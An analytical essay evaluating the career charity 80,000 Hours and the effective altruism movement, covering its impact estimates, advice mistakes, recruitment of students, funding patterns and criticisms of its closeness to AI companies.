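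In its first large evaluation, the charity 80,000 Hours tried to count the people whose career plans it had changed. Its *Summary of the annual review May 2014* (2014) gives a total of 107 "significant plan changes" by December 2013. The charity later scored each change on a scale that rose by factors of ten, so one person moving into a senior job could count for as much as 100 people making minor changes. By the end of 2018 it had recorded more than 130 changes with a score of 10. When it asked donors and researchers how much it was worth to get someone into a 100-point job one to three years sooner, they typically said more than $1 million in donations.

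The scores were too generous. Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at what is now Coefficient Giving, asked some of the people behind the highest-scoring changes in detail what they would have done without 80,000 Hours, and some gave it a much smaller role than it had claimed. According to 80,000 Hours' *Our mistakes*, Cotra estimated that the 2018 evaluation had overstated the charity's effect on the changes it tracked by a factor of two. Five changes that had scored 100 or more did not meet the stricter standard the charity then adopted. The charity had especially overestimated its effect on people who already had ties to effective altruism, because the community often helps them change careers anyway.

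A reader of the 2018 review suggested a further correction for replaceability, since a popular employer would otherwise have hired the next candidate. It isn't clear how much the scores already allowed for this. Employers in the movement have judged that getting their first choice instead of their second is worth about a third as much as filling the post at all. Using that fraction, a claimed benefit of 1,000 units falls to 500 after Cotra's correction and to about 167 after the reader's, though the displaced candidate's work elsewhere would add to that figure.

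More recently, the charity has published simpler figures. The table uses the review that 80,000 Hours published in 2025.

| Service | Period | Activity | Known results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job board | 2024 | 5,498 vacancies, about 960,000 clicks | 142 people found a job or other opportunity |
| Headhunting | 2023 to mid-2025 | 491 searches for employers | 24 placements in which the search made some difference |
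| Advice calls | 2024 | 9,444 applications, 1,317 calls | Average usefulness rating of 6.03 out of 7 |

The "other opportunities" include volunteer projects and grants, and not all the jobs are in AI safety. The charity thinks the true number of placements from its job board could be up to three times as high, because people often don't report them. It spent about $10.4 million in 2024. Dividing that by 142 gives $73,000 per known placement, or $24,000 if the true number is three times as high. Neither figure is the cost of one additional worker, because the budget also paid for a podcast, a website and advice calls, and some of the 142 would have found the same job another way.

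Employers' answers are more informative than clicks. 80,000 Hours surveyed 91 organisations for its *Half-year update*, which covers late 2025, and learned of about 181 new placements. The 45 organisations that gave usable answers said about a fifth of their top candidates had come through the charity's job board. They also received more weak applicants from it than in 2024.

80,000 Hours sometimes acts on disappointing results. It spent $4.8 million on social media advertising and YouTube sponsorship over two and a half years, then cut back when its own analysis found that the adverts weren't attracting its most promising users cheaply enough. But it describes its 2025 review as "more positively framed than it otherwise would be", and says it can't share much of its impact data because the data contain personal details or belong to other people. Outsiders therefore can't easily repeat Cotra's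 check.

### Which advice went wrong?

The charity kept a public list of its mistakes until early 2023. Few organisations do this, and those that don't can easily look better. The list shows how hard it is to give career advice to thousands of people at once.

Between about 2017 and 2019, 80,000 Hours gave readers the impression that it cared about little except AI. In early 2020 Brenton Mayer, a staff member, informally polled several highly engaged effective altruists and compared their answers with the staff's views. Those polled overestimated how highly the charity valued AI careers, relative to other work on the long-term future, by a factor of two to five. The charity then promoted a wider range of careers. By July 2022 it suspected that it had overcorrected and was understating how much AI mattered to it.

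Some people had already committed years to following the charity's earlier advice. In 2017 its advisers encouraged people to prepare for AI safety research. Early the next year, leading figures in the field told the charity that researchers should be good enough to get into one of the world's top three doctoral programmes in machine learning. The charity set its standard at the top ten instead, but was too unsure of it to tell people to change course. It also thought a machine-learning degree would leave them with good alternatives in policy, engineering and earning to give. Most jobs in the field don't require a doctorate now, so the stricter advice may also have put off people who would have done well.

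Other mistakes had worse consequences. On a call before 2019, an 80,000 Hours adviser was too relaxed about the dangers of some biology research. The person they advised later published work that they came to regret because it might help others develop dangerous technology. 80,000 Hours also presented Sam Bankman-Fried as a model of earning to give until FTX collapsed. He had been one of its significant donors, according to the Wikipedia article *80,000 Hours*, but that doesn't show that his donations bought the praise.

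### How did people arrive?

In the 2024 survey of effective altruists, which had about 2,000 respondents, 59% said 80,000 Hours was important for getting them involved in the movement. Personal contacts came second at 45%, and GiveWell third at 34%. Many respondents came to the survey through 80,000 Hours, which inflates its share, but the figure is still 53% without them. In 2014 it was about 20%.

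These answers are about joining effective altruism, not entering AI safety. The survey misses researchers who came from a university laboratory and never joined the movement. It also tends to miss people who tried to enter the field, failed and drifted away. The survey is good evidence that 80,000 Hours is one of the main ways people join the movement, but it can't show what share of AI safety staff came that way.

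When the survey asked what had most increased people's ability to do good, 34% named 80,000 Hours, second only to personal connections. The charity's recent career stories include Ethan Perez and Neel Nanda, both prominent safety researchers. If it caused or hastened even two such careers, that could matter more than hundreds of ordinary placements. But these are selected successes, and Cotra's interviews showed how easily people can reduce the credit they give when questioned about it.

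### Is the movement too close to the AI industry?

Williams argues that effective altruism has become too close to AI companies to stop them and too open to letting AI take over the future, and wants humanists to lead instead. The article appeared in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Frontiers* the day after the center released *The MisAnthropic Statement*, so this is a dispute within AI safety as well as an attack on it.

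The personal ties between Anthropic and effective altruism are well documented, and Shultz (2026) collects many of them in *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had links with GiveWell as early as 2008. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. The couple's 2017 wedding website described both as excited about effective altruism. The Amodeis have since distanced themselves from the movement, and Daniela said in 2025 that she didn't identify with the term.

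Money creates a more direct conflict. Effective altruism encouraged people to work at AI companies, and some of them became rich. These people can now donate to groups in the movement, including groups that evaluate or criticise those companies. A nonprofit hoping for gifts from Anthropic's staff has a reason to go easy on Anthropic, even if no donor asks it to. Shultz's examples show ties and incentives, but they don't show that anyone has softened a report. To show that, someone would have to compare the work of evaluators who depend on this money with that of evaluators who don't.

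The movement's opponents in Washington make nearly the opposite complaint. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Trump administration has attacked it for promoting AI "doom", which critics see as a distraction from the public's growing concern. David Sacks, an adviser to the president, says groups tied to effective altruism belong to a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that wants tougher regulation. Fortune (2025) reports that the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt has identified hundreds of groups calling for strict regulation of advanced AI or even a moratorium on it. She traces much of their money to a small group of effective altruist donors, who she says have spent more than $1 billion on existential risk from AI. Open Philanthropy, by her account by far the largest of these donors, objected.

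If Weiss-Blatt is even roughly right, the movement probably does something to restrain the industry. But people can favour safety tests and reporting rules while opposing anything that would stop their friends' company from building its next model. The $1 billion total covers all work on the risk, so it doesn't settle the argument with Williams. That would require knowing how much of the money goes to groups that want to halt frontier development.

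### Is the money going round in a circle?

In Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026), Jacob Davis argues that the movement's founding principles now matter less than building "a playground and safety net" for a small, privileged group. Davis notes that Coefficient Giving granted about $840 million in 2025. Nearly $490 million (58%) went to long-term and existential risks, mostly AI safety, and about $150 million (18%) went to global health and development.

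According to these figures, the largest funder now gives far more to AI safety than to global health. But the figures sort grants by subject, not recipient, so testing the headline's claim would require checking how many recipients belonged to the movement. Davis's evidence of recipients' ties to the movement is mostly the large number of conferences, think tanks and fellowships. Davis also notes that Manifund, a fundraising body in the movement, gave an administrative job to Caroline Ellison, a convicted fraudster and former associate of Bankman-Fried.

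AI safety research would look somewhat circular however well funders ran it, because research grants mostly pay researchers, who tend to believe in their subject, whereas a bed-net charity buys nets for strangers. Cancer charities employ cancer researchers too. The more serious problem is that a small community supplies the funders, the researchers, the people who train them and many of those who judge the results. Cotra's check, for example, was rigorous and embarrassed the charity, but Cotra worked for the charity's largest funder.

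Davis also says AI safety fails the movement's own tests, because there is no robust technical plan for making AI safe and because a problem that has produced a company worth $1.5 trillion can't be neglected. The first point is a fair challenge to anyone who assumes the work will succeed. In the second, Davis confuses investment in building AI with investment in making it safe. Anthropic's valuation reflects what investors expect it to earn from AI, and heavy investment in building AI makes work on its dangers more urgent if few people do it.

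### Are poverty, health and animals losing out?

Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch* accuses the movement of attracting people with evidence-based charities for the global poor and then steering them towards fears about AI. The charge fits some periods better than others. 80,000 Hours has ranked AI first since 2016, and readers in 2019 thought it cared about little else. But 80,000 Hours says a reader in 2022 could have left without understanding its priorities well enough. It now states its focus openly, so someone who arrives today is unlikely to be surprised.

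Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, rejects the idea that effective altruism has become AI safety. In eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), he agrees that AI gets the most emphasis but says global health has received "much more money" for many years. He gives no totals. His claim and the Coefficient Giving figures seem to conflict but could both be true, because the figures cover one funder in one year and he was speaking of the whole movement over a longer period. GiveWell also raises money from many other donors. The balance may now be shifting.

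Members still support the older causes. Jamie E and Moss (2024), in *EA Survey*, found that respondents in 2022 rated global poverty and AI risk highest, with biosecurity close behind. 80,000 Hours shifted its focus to AGI in 2025. It has since spent less time finding jobs in global health, climate change and animal welfare, and says it might miss vacancies at less established organisations in those fields.

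Whether AI safety takes people and money from other causes depends on where they would otherwise have gone. A dollar that Coefficient Giving spends on AI research can't also buy a bed net. But a software engineer who moves into AI safety might otherwise have stayed at a technology company, in which case global health loses nobody. The surveys don't show how many people would otherwise have worked on poverty or animals. Governments and other large donors supply most of the world's health aid, so the movement's shift changes the total only slightly, although it may badly hurt a charity that relied on its support.

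Some effective altruists worry that if members stop comparing causes and just work on AI, they may fail to notice when something else becomes more important. Koehler, replying for 80,000 Hours, says any organisation needs a more immediate goal to stand in for "doing good". The charity used to aim at career changes in general, and now aims at helping AGI go well. That is reasonable as long as someone keeps checking that the substitute still serves the real goal, which is harder for an adviser whose job, friends and funding all depend on AI being the top priority. The forum post *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* proposes applying the movement's habit of comparing neglected problems to AI itself, by working on subjects such as the welfare of AI systems, AI persuasion and the concentration of human power. This would give effective altruists distinctive work, but it wouldn't address the concern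 that they stopped working on malaria too soon.

### Does it recruit people too young?

34th Street Magazine's *Saving Everyone, Everywhere, Across Space and Time* (2026) describes the first general meeting of a revived effective altruism club at the University of Pennsylvania, where students talked about their careers. The club's president is an engineering student due to graduate in 2029. A student at that stage may choose a degree because of an argument about extinction that depends on probabilities they can't check, and may make most of their friends among people who already accept the argument.

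In the 2024 survey, only about 8% of respondents had first heard of effective altruism through a local or university group. But 31% said a group had been important in getting them involved, a share that rose from 19% among the least engaged members to 41% among the most engaged. So groups matter more for deepening commitment than for finding people. About 31% of respondents had first encountered the movement through active outreach, such as an advert, a group or a talk. Another 45% had encountered it without any outreach, which suggests that its recruiters have less influence than critics fear.

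Groups have good reasons to approach students, who have few obligations, can still choose what to study, and have most of their working lives ahead of them. Waiting until they are 35 would protect them from choosing a degree rashly, but changing careers would be much harder by then. It would be fairer to judge groups on whether they tell students the odds of finding a job and introduce them to people who disagree.

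The complaint that recruitment favours a few elite universities rests mainly on examples, such as Pennsylvania. Remote programmes such as SPAR reach much further. 80,000 Hours also seems to reach a broader group than word of mouth. It was the first point of contact for 22% of non-White respondents, compared with 13% of White ones. This evidence is about outreach and doesn't show who eventually gets the jobs.

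### Do shared beliefs narrow the field's thinking?

Employers who want staff to share their mission may end up hiring people who also share their blind spots. 80,000 Hours has struggled to diversify its own staff. In 2017 it said that its community was heavily tilted towards white men, and its team more so. Its full-time core team included three white men in 2014 and seven in 2017, despite efforts to recruit more widely. This is old evidence about one small employer, and people of the same race and sex can disagree about AI.

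The charity also has an example from its own hiring that supports selecting for commitment. In 2019 and early 2020 it ran two recruitment rounds for an operations post, looking for experience in office management or as a personal assistant, and hired nobody. It then put less weight on experience, looked for unusually capable people who strongly shared its mission, and found someone. One hire can't settle the question, especially since the charity also gave more weight to general ability.

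Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues' *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024) is a qualitative analysis of the AI safety community's forums and careers advice, forecasting, research, and prize competitions. They argue that recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other. For example, a newcomer may learn which questions matter from a forum, get advice from a charity that takes the same view, win a prize for work on those questions, and then write the posts that the next newcomer reads. Funders can strengthen this cycle by rewarding work that existing members recognise as important.

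An analysis of this kind can explain how a community might come to agree without good reason, but it can't show how often this happens or that the shared beliefs are false. Physicists also learn from similar textbooks and train their successors, but they can run an experiment that proves the textbook wrong. Someone who forecasts human extinction may wait decades for a clear answer, so outside criticism matters more in AI safety.

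Members argue in public about whether to work at Anthropic, how soon powerful AI will arrive, and whether poverty deserves more attention. But disagreeing may be riskier on some subjects than on others. One self-described effective altruist who favours faster AI development complains that slowing it down has become a "sacred" value that unites the community more than its other principles do. That is only one person's account, but a survey could test it more widely by asking members which opinions they hide from colleagues, and comparing the answers of those whose jobs depend on the movement with the answers of those whose jobs don't.

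### What about the people who find no place?

The published counts of placements leave out people who retrain, apply for a year and give up. Some lose savings or seniority, and some, like the medical graduate who spent 300 hours on applications, come to feel that the movement doesn't want them. 80,000 Hours has accepted some responsibility. It says it should have made clearer that there are valuable jobs outside effective altruist organisations, and that a blog post saying so wasn't enough to stop people from focusing on the few jobs inside them.

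Suppose 100 people each spend six months retraining and applying, which takes 50 years of work in total. Twenty of them find jobs in AI safety and stay for five years, but ten of those would have entered the field anyway. The effort therefore adds 50 years of safety work, the same amount of time it took. It is still worthwhile if a year of safety work does much more good than a year of what these people would otherwise have done, as advocates believe. But the other 80 people each gave up half a year without contributing to that benefit.

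A plan can therefore be a good bet for the community but a bad one for most of the people who follow it. Advisers can reply that the 80 were adults who knew the risk, and that many gained useful skills. The point about risk is fair only if someone told them the odds. The point about skills may well be true of people who learned machine learning, but it is less true of those who spent the time on unpaid projects and work tests that no other employer will see.

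80,000 Hours could find out how common these losses are by surveying everyone who applied for an advice call in a given year, including the thousands it didn't speak to. Two years after they applied, it could ask them what they had tried, what they had lost by trying it and where they were working.
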